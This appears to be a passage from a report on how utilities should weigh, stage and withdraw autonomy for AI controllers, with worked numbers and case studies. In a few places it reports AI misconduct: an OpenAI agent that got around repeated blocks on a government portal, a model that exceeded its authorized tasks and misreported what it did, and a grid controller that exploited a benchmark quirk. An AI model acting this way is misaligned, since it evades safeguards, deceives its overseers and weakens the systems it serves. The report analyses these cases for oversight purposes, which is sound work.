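OpenAI's records seem to have been detailed enough for its email to state that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. But the company found this only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Services Australia apparently learned of the breach only from the email. A pumping station could log every command and fail in the same way if nobody read the log until the end of the quarter. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent ran into repeated blocks and got around them. An alarm on repeated blocked requests might have alerted either organisation on the first morning.

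OpenAI attributed the 29 days between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false report wastes other people's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it investigated. Services Australia took only about four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability after it found the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

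The agency was also slow to respond. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that they could manage it better. The national signals intelligence agency heard about the episode the following Tuesday, half an hour before the portal went offline. But 83 of the 88 days had passed before the email arrived, so a perfect response by the agency would have shortened the episode by only about 6 percent.

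The harm appears to have been small. Officials rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. That finding depends on OpenAI's logs being complete, so Services Australia also searched its own. The portal publishes statistics and does not control equipment, so the case is better evidence about detection and notification than about physical danger.

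In November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendations call for officials to consider deadlines for reporting AI-related cyber incidents, but they create no duty to report and set no start date.

A utility can set a deadline for vendor warnings in its contracts without waiting for a law. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to require a vendor to notify them when it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If a controller's mistakes can flood a street within minutes, the vendor should telephone someone on duty within hours of finding such signs. But a contract wouldn't have helped with the Medicare portal, because the agent belonged to a company that wasn't working for the agency. To receive warnings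 from people it has no contract with, a utility needs a contact address that someone monitors at night. It can test this by sending an urgent message overnight and timing the reply.

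## Weighing the four measures in a decision

After measuring a controller's productivity, safety, predictability and observability, a company still has to decide whether to grant it autonomy. At the pumping station the results conflict, because the energy saving favors autonomy but the erratic pumping in storms and the gaps in the records count against it.

The company could combine the measures in a weighted score, or convert gains and harms into expected monetary value. It could also set minimums for the assurance measures and use productivity only to rank the systems that meet them. These methods can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

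### Weighted scores

Suppose a utility scores two systems from 0 to 100 on each measure. These scores and the other worked figures in this section are illustrative.

| | Productivity | Safety | Predictability | Observability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 77.5 |
| System B | 50 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 73.75 |

With equal weights, A wins because its 45-point lead in productivity outweighs its deficits of 25 points in safety and 5 in predictability. The method assumes that a point gained on any measure, such as energy saving, can make up for a point lost in safety, even in a system that is already dangerous.

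The answer also depends on the weights. If productivity gets more than about 18 percent of the total weight and the three assurance measures split the rest equally, A wins. A manager who prefers A can argue for 25 percent and one who prefers B for 15, and no evidence from the plant will show which of them is right.

The scales matter just as much. Suppose a productivity score of 100 stands for a 20 percent energy saving. If somebody redefines it as a 40 percent saving, both productivity scores halve. A's average falls to 65.6 and B's to 67.5, so B now wins although neither system has changed.

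A weighted score works when every option is acceptable and the differences are matters of preference, as with two forecasting programs that only display their output on a screen. It does not work when a low score on one measure could mean a disaster.

### Expected monetary value

Money at least gives the scales a meaning. The calculation is:

net yearly value = yearly gain − (increase in the yearly chance of harm × cost of the harm)

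Suppose a system saves a utility $2 million a year but raises the yearly chance of a $500 million outage from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The added expected loss is 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, so the utility loses an average of $500,000 a year. If the chance rose only to 0.4 percent, the utility would instead gain an average of $500,000 a year.

| Yearly chance of the outage with the system | Added expected loss | Net yearly value |
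|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | +$2.0 million |
| 0.3% | $1.0 million | +$1.0 million |
| 0.5% | $2.0 million | $0 |
| 0.6% | $2.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 1.1% | $5.0 million | −$3.0 million |

A short trial can't show which row is correct. If the yearly chance of an outage is 0.6 percent, a one-year trial will still pass without one 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent if the chance is 0.1 percent. Managers who first consider the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 49.9 percent after one year without an outage, and 48.7 percent after ten. By the rule of three, it would take 600 years without an outage to show that the yearly chance is below 0.5 percent.

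Even if the annual chance of an outage is 0.6 percent, the utility has a 94 percent chance of going ten years without one and saving $20 million. The manager who adopted the system would then look wise, even though adopting it was a bad bet.

Counting the events that can lead to an outage is quicker than counting outages. If an interlock fails once in 100 demands, a 0.6 percent annual chance of an outage implies 0.6 dangerous demands a year. At that rate, a plant would have only a 5 percent chance of going five years without such a demand. Ten comparable plants could supply five years of data in six months if their failures were independent.

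Using expected value also assumes that the utility can average its losses over time. A large insurer can do this, but a small utility can't if the first outage bankrupts it.

The calculation can leave out other people's losses too. If the utility would pay only $100 million of the $500 million and its customers the rest, its own added expected loss is $0.5 million a year. The system then looks worth $1.5 million a year to the utility, though it costs society $0.5 million. Availability is itself a safety benefit, so if the system also prevented small outages worth $1 million a year to customers, society's loss would become a gain of $0.5 million. A regulator should first find out whose losses and gains the calculation includes.

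### Minimums first, then productivity

If the utility requires at least 75 on each assurance measure, A fails on safety and only B qualifies, despite its lower average. If several systems qualified, the utility would choose the most productive one. If none did, it would leave control of the plant as it is.

This method assumes that a high score on another measure cannot make up for a low one on safety, predictability or observability. The result is as sensitive to the chosen minimum as the weighted score is to its weights. With a minimum of 60, both systems qualify and A wins on productivity. With any minimum above 60 and up to 80, only B qualifies, and above 80 neither does. But engineers can base a minimum on something outside the scoring exercise, such as a number of spills a year, whereas a weight usually rests on opinion alone.

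Measurement error can change the decision when a score is close to the minimum. If a safety score of 77 could be off by five points either way, the true score may be as low as 72. The company can require the low end of that range to meet the minimum. This puts the burden of proof on the new system, but a good one can still pass once more testing narrows the range.

The method also ignores differences in safety above the minimum. It would rank a system that scores 76 on safety above one that scores 99 if the first had a slightly lower electricity bill, so a second rule has to account for those differences.

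### Where a minimum comes from

Before using a score of 75 in a decision, engineers need to connect it to a level of harm that people will tolerate. Current performance is the obvious starting point. If a station controlled by float switches spills once every two years, the company can require the AI controller to spill no more often.

That comparison is fair to the new system because it counts the failures of old equipment and tired staff. But two systems with the same average number of spills can differ greatly in how many stations fail at once. Thirty stations under float switches would have about 15 spills a year, mostly one at a time. Thirty copies of one controller could have the same average if they all failed on one night every two years, when the company has crews for perhaps three stations. The minimum should limit both the average and the number of stations that can fail together.

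Railways have a formal version of this comparison, which French practice calls *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good") and the European railway standard EN 50126 describes. A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Designers can therefore accept a few more injuries at the doors in return for fewer collisions, but a faster timetable doesn't justify greater overall risk. The choice of existing system determines how strict the test is. If neighbouring companies already run their pumps with good conventional controllers, comparing a new system with forty-year-old float switches sets the standard too low.

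The second rule, from British safety law, is that a company must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests treating a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as generally intolerable, and one below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the company has to keep looking for reasonable precautions.

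The pumping station shows how ALARP differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test. After its bad software update, the controller would have caused one harmful event a century. If such an event costs £400,000, the expected harm is £4,000 a year, and an interlock ten times as reliable would remove £3,600 of it. If that interlock costs £7,000 a year, it fails a cost-benefit test, but ALARP probably requires it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If it costs £70,000 a year, the company could reasonably refuse to install it. The law sets no exact ratio, so costs between these two figures are open to argument.

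The minimums for predictability and observability depend on which safeguards the safety case relies on. If the company relies on a supervisor to correct a stopped pump within eight minutes, even its slowest drill has to take less than that. If it relies on the operating envelope to keep the controller operating safely, the controller has to behave as forecast up to the edge of that envelope.

### How a grid competition prices blackouts

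Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019, combines operating cost and blackouts in one number. Its organisers include RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. Competitors submit programs that control a simulated grid, usually in five-minute steps over a week, and a run ends if any customers lose their supply.

The first edition of the challenge came close to using a minimum. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that a program scored zero for any scenario that ended early and otherwise earned points for the spare capacity it left on the lines.

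Later editions put a price on the blackout instead. Anguiano Batanero, Fernández Pascual and Barbero Jiménez (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, give the cost of a scenario in this form:

total cost = operating cost up to the blackout + blackout cost from then until the end of the scenario

In their simple network, the operating cost at each step is the energy lost in the lines multiplied by the price of energy. The blackout cost is β × demand × price, where β is a penalty factor greater than 1. In larger networks, the operating cost also includes payments for changing generators' output and using batteries.

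The organisers then convert cost into a score. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scale for 2020, when each program faced 24 week-long scenarios and received its average score across them.

| Result in one scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | −100 |
| Same cost as a program that does nothing | 0 |
| Scenario completed | 80 |
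| Scenario completed with operating cost a further 20% lower | 100 |

This scale mainly rewards survival, with a smaller bonus for economy. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues write in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) that the penalty for a blackout is so large that a program which completes a scenario will always outscore one that doesn't. Within a single scenario, survival therefore works much like a minimum requirement.

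Averaging over scenarios weakens the penalty for blackouts. A program that completes all 24 weeks without saving any money scores 80. One that blacks out immediately in two weeks but scores 100 in the other 22 averages 83.3, so a program with two blackouts can outscore one with none. In practice no program came close to either figure, and the winner of the 2020 track with simulated attacks scored 59.26. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports an average of about 42 for a baseline program it compared with a new method. The baseline's median run lasted 1,263 steps, or a little over four days.

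The formula also penalizes a blackout less if it happens late in the week. A collapse on the last evening adds only a few hours of unmet demand, although engineers on a real grid would need just as long to restore supply as after an earlier one.

The 2021 edition also gave credit for warnings. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) gives the total as 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating-cost score. A program got 100 for alarms if it avoided a blackout, or if it failed but raised the alarm 35 minutes ahead and named the right part of the grid. One that failed without a useful warning got −200. After weighting, that warning raised a failed program's total by 90 points. Each alarm used up a unit of the operator's attention, and programs regained only 1.5 units a day, to discourage constant alarms. Scoring warnings is a sensible way to reward predictability,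 since a program that signals when it is about to fail is easier to supervise.

The 2026 score is 0.8 × operating score + 0.2 × low-carbon score, and the low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry, a controller that relies on optimisation and simulation instead of a learned rule. It completed 184 of 208 validation scenarios with a score of 72.93, then 189 of 208 final-test scenarios with a score of 64.39. The team hasn't found out why the score fell while completions rose. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the controller had caused more blackouts in the final test.

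It also gained from a quirk of the benchmark. The simulator attacks the grid by disconnecting lines, but it cancels an attack on a region if one of that region's vulnerable lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of three regions when the grid isn't heavily loaded. It completed 706 of 764 practice runs and suffered 62 attacks. When the researchers switched off this step, attacks rose to 2,378 and completions fell to 679.

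Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the lost redundancy. A grid operator who licensed the controller based on its score might therefore get a weaker grid. Before using any benchmark result as a minimum requirement, the operator should check how the system achieved it.

### The case for minimums

Thapa and colleagues define a trustworthy AI workflow in infrastructure as one that stays bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under realistic conditions. The definition requires all four qualities, so averaging them would make little sense. A system that engineers can audit perfectly but can't stop could still get a passable average, even though it isn't trustworthy. Thapa and colleagues also recommend limiting a system's authority, its connections and how far its failures can spread.

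Suppose a company is choosing among ten vendors whose systems have the same true risk, and it overestimates the risk of some and underestimates the risk of others. If it chooses the system with the highest expected value, it will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Much of the error will be in the risk estimates, because energy savings are easy to measure and rare disasters are not. A minimum that uses the pessimistic end of the estimate gives some protection, since a system with little evidence behind it can't pass just because its estimated risk happens to be too low.

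DeBardeleben makes the related point that controls around a system can't make up for badly underestimating its risk. To him, trust means being willing to delegate once somebody has assessed and limited the risk, so the assessment has to come first. His example is Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour in the model, but that good result didn't offset the danger of its hacking ability, which could do serious damage without safeguards, so Anthropic still restricted access to it.

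Pendleton and colleagues' argument for acting early also favours minimums, because a rejected system can apply again next year, while lost skills are hard to recover. They think AI investment has enough momentum to continue despite the cost of resilience measures. This argument is less persuasive for a small water company, which has no share in the hundreds of billions of dollars they mention. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies also put resilience ahead of efficiency, though only until evaluation methods mature.

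### The case against minimums

The best-known argument about the harm of waiting concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over the long run, even though a strict minimum would have looked more cautious.

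Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that there are risks on every side of a decision, so a rule against taking risks would also forbid precautions. A utility that refuses an AI system has chosen the risks of its present equipment and staff.

Those risks are real. DeBardeleben concedes that people fail constantly and that many AI systems will outperform many people. Marot and colleagues, in their paper on trust, cite the Texas power cuts of early 2021 as proof that operators need better tools to deal with rare events. Texas is a weaker example than it sounds, because the main problem was that power plants and gas supplies failed in the cold, which control-room software could not have fixed. Marot and colleagues don't argue for full autonomy either. They expect people to remain in charge of the grid for the foreseeable future because it has to be so reliable.

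The complaint that minimums are arbitrary is harder to answer. System A lost because somebody chose a minimum of 75 rather than 60. Basing the minimum on how well the infrastructure runs today helps, but someone still has to decide whether matching current performance is enough or whether the public deserves a margin above it.

The harm from delay depends heavily on whether early use would expose a mistake. Suppose the water company's 30 stations have a total of 15 spills a year, and the company thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the controller would halve the number of spills and a 30 percent chance that it would double it. Suppose also that six months of either testing or live use would show which is true.

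| Policy over ten years | Expected number of spills avoided |
|---|---|
| Test for six months, then adopt only if the controller is better | 49.9 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw it after six months if it is worse | 50.3 |
| Adopt now and never review the decision | 7.5 |

Here the delay does almost no harm on average, and adopting the controller at once does only slightly more, provided that the company really would withdraw it. Critics of strict minimums have a strong case when harms are frequent and limited, as they are here, and also when the present system kills people every week, as human drivers do.

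Six months of live operation would reveal almost nothing about the risk of a $500 million outage, so the company could keep a bad system for decades without finding out. Kalra and Groves's argument doesn't easily apply to such an outage, because car crashes are common enough to count and mostly happen one at a time. For a rare catastrophe, a minimum based on independent protection and demand rates seems clearly better than an expected-value calculation that relies on a guessed probability. For a few extra spills or a higher repair bill, expected value is good enough and wastes less.

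### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026, although it concerned the public release of a model, not the control of a plant. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model went beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. In this report's terms, the first is a failure to stay within granted authority and the second is a failure of observability.

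The model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. The same trait may well have produced both the improvement and the overreach, since a model that pushes through obstacles will push through some that people put there on purpose. A weighted score would have counted persistence as a gain and overreach as a separate loss, and a large enough gain would have outweighed the loss.

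Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, used the language of both methods to describe the decision, saying that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off but also that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and communication. OpenAI seems to have applied a minimum, because the model's better performance didn't make up for falling short. But the press accounts don't say where the bar was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a fixed minimum or a judgement made at the time. OpenAI was also under scrutiny for earlier incidents, so it had less to lose by being cautious than it would have had a year before.

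Results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show why a minimum requirement should not rest on one test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model exceeded its authorised target in 0 percent of cases in a new evaluation, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. The two evaluations covered different situations, and a release rule based only on OpenAI's would have missed the problem the institute found.

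OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is some evidence that a minimum can redirect work without stopping it, although a software company can replace a product much faster than a utility can replace a control system.

### Who should decide

Under DeBardeleben's rule, whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver. The same rule should apply to the people who propose the AI system. A project team that has spent two years on a controller should supply the evidence but have no vote on whether that evidence is enough.

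The company's board should decide how much harm the public should tolerate, within limits set by its regulator, because the people who would live with the sewage do not attend the project meeting. Whether a particular controller meets the board's limit is a technical judgement, which a named senior engineer who knows the plant should make.

That engineer can't also have an energy target. Suppose a manager receives 1 percent of the $2 million yearly saving as a bonus, or $20,000, and would lose $1 million in future earnings if the big outage happened. The added risk of 0.5 percent costs the manager an average of $5,000 a year, a quarter of the bonus. Even an honest manager will find the optimistic estimates easier to believe.

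Separation therefore has to cover pay, promotion and reporting lines. The approving engineer's pay should not depend on output, cost or launch dates, and the engineer should report to the board, not the head of operations. The engineer also needs a testing budget that the project team can't cut, and should sign the minimums before the team runs its tests. If the board overrules a refusal, it should do so in writing, with reasons. For this to work, the board needs safety measures of its own, which the board at Callide's operator lacked.

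An approver who is blamed for accidents but not for delays will tend to refuse requests. Each refusal should therefore include the estimated harm of keeping the present system, the evidence that would change the decision, and a review date. A small water company without a spare senior engineer could borrow one from a neighbouring company or hire an outside assessor, whose fee should not depend on the decision.

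## Granting autonomy in stages and withdrawing it

An approving engineer can grant autonomy in stages. The water company can give its pump controller a little authority, collect evidence, and then give it more or take some back. Official guidance recommends this gradual approach but leaves operators to decide how long each stage should last and what would justify moving to the next.

### Six stages

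In this table, the senior engineer is the one who reports to the board and has no stake in the project.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs | What the stage can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline testing on recorded and simulated data | The controller passes replayed storms and sensor faults, and fails only where engineers predicted | Station's control engineer | Faults in live data; conditions nobody simulated |
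| Shadow operation on live data, with outputs that control nothing | Complete records, and no proposed command outside the limits | Control-room manager | What happens after the controller's own actions |
| Advice, which an operator enters by hand or ignores | An explanation for every rejection, and few rejections of dangerous advice | Senior engineer | How the controller behaves when nobody filters it |
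| Action after approval | Commands arrive and take effect; handovers succeed | Senior engineer | Mistakes that build up when nobody interrupts |
| Autonomous action within narrow limits | Interlock activations and near misses stay below the agreed rate through enough disturbances | Senior engineer | Behaviour outside those limits |
| Wider limits | The same evidence for the new conditions, renewed at each review | Senior engineer, and the board if the tolerated harm changes | Very rare events |

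Shadow operation does not show how a controller would handle the results of its own decisions. The float switches are still running the pumps, so the controller receives only the water levels that result from the switches' control. It could propose too low a pump speed every five minutes for an hour and never have to respond to the high water that would have followed.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a related problem with the cooling plants of large buildings. The existing rule-based controller had repeated many of the same settings, so their model could predict energy use well from conditions such as the weather without learning the effect of the settings. They eventually trained the model only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

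The water company can partly fix this by connecting the shadow controller to a simulated well that receives the real inflow. The simulated level then responds to the controller's own decisions, but only as accurately as the simulator models the well.

### Why filtered advice proves little

Suppose the controller makes 1,000 recommendations during the advice stage, 30 of them dangerous, and operators reject 27 of the 30. Three dangerous actions go ahead, a rate of 0.3 percent. Acting alone, the controller would have taken all 30, a rate of 3 percent. A company that judges the controller by the plant's performance during this stage will underestimate its error rate tenfold.

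Counting rejected recommendations as errors helps, but even the resulting 3 percent may be too low an estimate of the error rate without an operator. After each rejection, the operator keeps the well in a normal state, and the next recommendation starts from there. A controller running on its own has to deal with the consequences of its first mistake, in conditions it may never have encountered.

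Operators reject good advice when it looks strange, so the advisory stage can hide a system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. To find both, evaluators can replay each rejected recommendation in simulation and see what would have happened if operators had followed it.

The stage in which the system acts after approval also tests the path from the software to the pump. Google's cooling system and Yokogawa's chemical-plant controller, both described below, seem to have skipped this stage, going from advice that staff carried out to direct control. This suggests that the stage can be short for routine commands, though it may well be permanent for the bypass valve.

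### How long a stage must last

A stage can test the controller only in conditions that occur during that stage. If disturbances occur at random, on average *r* times a year, the chance that a stage of *t* years contains none is e^(−rt). If the company is worried about storms that come twice a year on average, then for a 90-day trial rt is 2 × 90/365, or about 0.49, and the trial has about a 61 percent chance of ending without a storm.

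| Length of stage | Chance of no disturbance, at two a year |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 83% |
| 90 days | 61% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 year | 14% |
| 18 months | 5% |

Storms are not spread evenly through the year. If both of a year's storms usually come in the winter half, a 90-day winter trial has a 37 percent chance of missing both, and a summer trial will almost certainly miss them. Running the trial at 30 stations includes more local faults, but a regional storm still counts as only one event. If each station has a blocked pump twice a year, a 90-day trial at all 30 will include about 15 blockages.

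Handling one storm well is weak evidence that a controller is reliable. A controller that mishandles three storms in ten will still get through a single storm 70 percent of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 storms without a failure to show that the controller mishandles fewer than one in ten, which would take 15 years at two storms a year.

Replaying ten years of records fills much of this gap, since they contain about 20 such storms. Tests at the station cover some of what the simulator may get wrong. On a dry day, staff can keep the pumps off until the water is half a metre higher than usual, which takes about eight minutes at 40 litres a second, and then hand the well to the controller. They can also disable a pump or disconnect a sensor, with someone standing by. These tests don't reproduce a rapidly rising inflow, so the rule for ending a stage should require a minimum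 number of events as well as days. For example, the company could require at least 90 days and two real storms, which would take a year on average.

Several such stages add up to years. The company can avoid most of that delay by moving each operating condition through the stages separately. For example, the controller could act alone in dry weather and return to shadow operation during storms, when the float switches would take control. Storms are rare, so this would lose little of the saving.

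### Google's cooling system

The best-known move from advice to autonomy happened in Google's data centres. Google (2016) described a system that recommended how to run pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations stayed within operating limits.

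Google reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40 percent and total energy overhead, which includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies, by 15 percent. Its graph covered one typical day of testing, when staff turned the system's recommendations on and then off. This is decent evidence that the system had an effect, but it doesn't show how the system would perform in a heat wave.

The operators asked for the system to control the cooling directly. They had learned useful habits from its advice, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*). By August 2018 the system was in direct control at several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the actions with the lowest predicted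 energy use that satisfied its safety constraints.

Google built eight safety mechanisms into its AI control system. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The local control system then checked them again against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules on site would take over.

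Savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months. They could have been higher, but Google deliberately limited the system's operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured. This order seems right, because a cooling failure could have interrupted services that huge numbers of people use, while the last few percent of savings would only have reduced an electricity bill.

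The 40 and 30 percent figures aren't comparable, because the 2018 figure measures energy per unit of cooling against the sites' own past performance. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the savings was lost to safety measures. Weather may also explain some of the rise over nine months. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water.

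### What has followed

The strongest later evidence comes from trials by Luo and colleagues, who worked with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, to adapt Google's method for two sites. One was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

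The AI saved 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. These figures are far below 30 percent, but the comparison was much fairer. Engineers had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near its capacity. The AI stayed within temperature and flow limits about as often as the conventional controller did.

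*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on those two experiments as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed example of reinforcement learning. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) reported a separate experiment in which their system could regulate a server floor after a few hours of exploration. It takes months, however, to find out how such a system behaves in conditions that those few hours didn't include.

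Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the 2016 figure remains the industry's benchmark, but warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. Savings depend heavily on how much overhead a site starts with. Google now reports overhead of 0.09 units of energy for each unit of computing, against an industry average of 0.54. If all of that overhead were cooling, a further 30 percent cut in cooling energy would save about 2.5 percent of total electricity at Google and 10.5 percent at an average site.

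### The Yokogawa controller

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, tested its controller on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi. The column purifies butadiene, which is used to make synthetic rubber. Conventional control couldn't keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

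The companies trained the controller on a simulator. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product below standard. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could stop it.

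In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. If the operators had still been choosing which of its recommendations to follow, they might have rejected those moves.

Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of testing, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The company reported that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's own user conference that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems from the model.

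A 35-day trial has an 83 percent chance of missing a disturbance that occurs twice a year on average, so the later operating record is much more valuable than the trial. Still, four years without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.75 failures a year at 95 percent confidence. That is acceptable for a valve backed by interlocks, but demonstrating even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would take 34 years without a failure.

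Nearly every claim comes from the vendor, Yokogawa, or its customer, ENEOS. They made the 2023 announcement jointly, and Yokogawa supported Control Global's article. The claim to be a world first rests on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. The 40 percent saving is relative to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use, and the companies don't report an alternating trial like Trane's. But ENEOS would bear the cost of bad rubber, and it has kept the controller running, so the claim that the system keeps working over time is more convincing than the reported size of the saving.

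The two systems differ most in their fallback when the AI is switched off. Google's cooling returned to rules that could run it unaided. At Yokkaichi, conventional control had never managed those two valves, so the fallback depends on operators doing a job that the AI has done for years.

### Triggers for withdrawal

Before a stage begins, the company should write down which results will trigger a response and what each response will be. Otherwise, staff will debate the first bad result instead of acting on it.

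| Trigger at the pumping station | Response | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Water rises for two minutes with both pumps idle | Float switches take over that station | Independent timer, at once |
| Inflow exceeds 120 litres a second, or the level sensors differ by more than five centimetres | Float switches take over that station | Independent monitor, at once |
| Complete records fall below 99.9% of commands in a week | Shadow operation at that station | Control-room manager, same day |
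| Two genuine interlock activations across 30 stations in a calendar month | Shadow operation at all stations | Senior engineer, same day |
| Any spill that the controller caused | Shadow operation at all stations | Senior engineer, at once |

The last two responses cover every station because copies of one controller share its flaws.

A trigger has to catch a real decline without firing constantly. At the agreed rate of 0.1 dangerous demands per station per year, 30 stations would average 0.25 a month. The chance of two or more in a month is then 2.6 percent, so a trigger of two would withdraw a healthy controller's authority about once every three years. If a bad update raised the rate tenfold, this trigger would have a 71 percent chance of catching it in the first month. A trigger of three would reduce false withdrawals to about one in 39 years, but the chance of catching the bad update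 in the first month would drop to 46 percent. A month on the float switches costs the company about £8,700 in lost savings, so the more sensitive trigger is worth the extra false withdrawals.

A monitor that automatically returns control to the AI needs a stricter limit for returning control than for withdrawing it. If both limits are 120 litres a second and inflow hovers around that level, control may switch back and forth every few minutes and wear out the pumps. The monitor could instead return control only after inflow has stayed below 100 litres a second for an hour.

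### Drills

A fallback will deteriorate if nobody uses it. Regularly returning control to the float switches would keep them in use, and the company also needs those periods to measure its savings fairly. Staff need practice too. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, and suggest training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses.

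In a drill, a supervisor switches the controller off without warning while a second person stands ready to intervene. The operator has to notice, work out the state of the well and run the pumps by hand. The company records how long this takes and how high the water rises. Some drills should start with the water at the highest level the controller lets it reach, and some should take place at night.

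Four drills a year at each of 30 stations make 120 drills a year. If all of them succeed, the upper bound on the chance of failure is 2.5 percent, provided that the drills resemble real emergencies. The company should also count drills for each operator, because otherwise a few volunteers could do them all.

### Restoring authority

The controller can resume automatically after an ordinary departure from the operating envelope, such as during a storm, but after a fault it should stay off until a person restores it. Before then, the senior engineer should confirm that the project team has found the cause and reproduced the fault, that the corrected controller passes a replay of the incident and all earlier tests, and that the fallback still works. The controller then restarts in shadow operation.

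Going back to an earlier version of an agent is often quicker than repairing the new one, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a known-good version for this purpose. The earlier version's operating record still applies if the plant hasn't changed, but a repaired version has to build a new record, which would take a year across 30 stations.

Sometimes engineers never find the cause. The company can then narrow the envelope to exclude the conditions in which the fault occurred, but if those conditions were ordinary, it should leave the controller off.

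### Evidence that expires

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may survive | Tests before authority returns |
|---|---|---|---|
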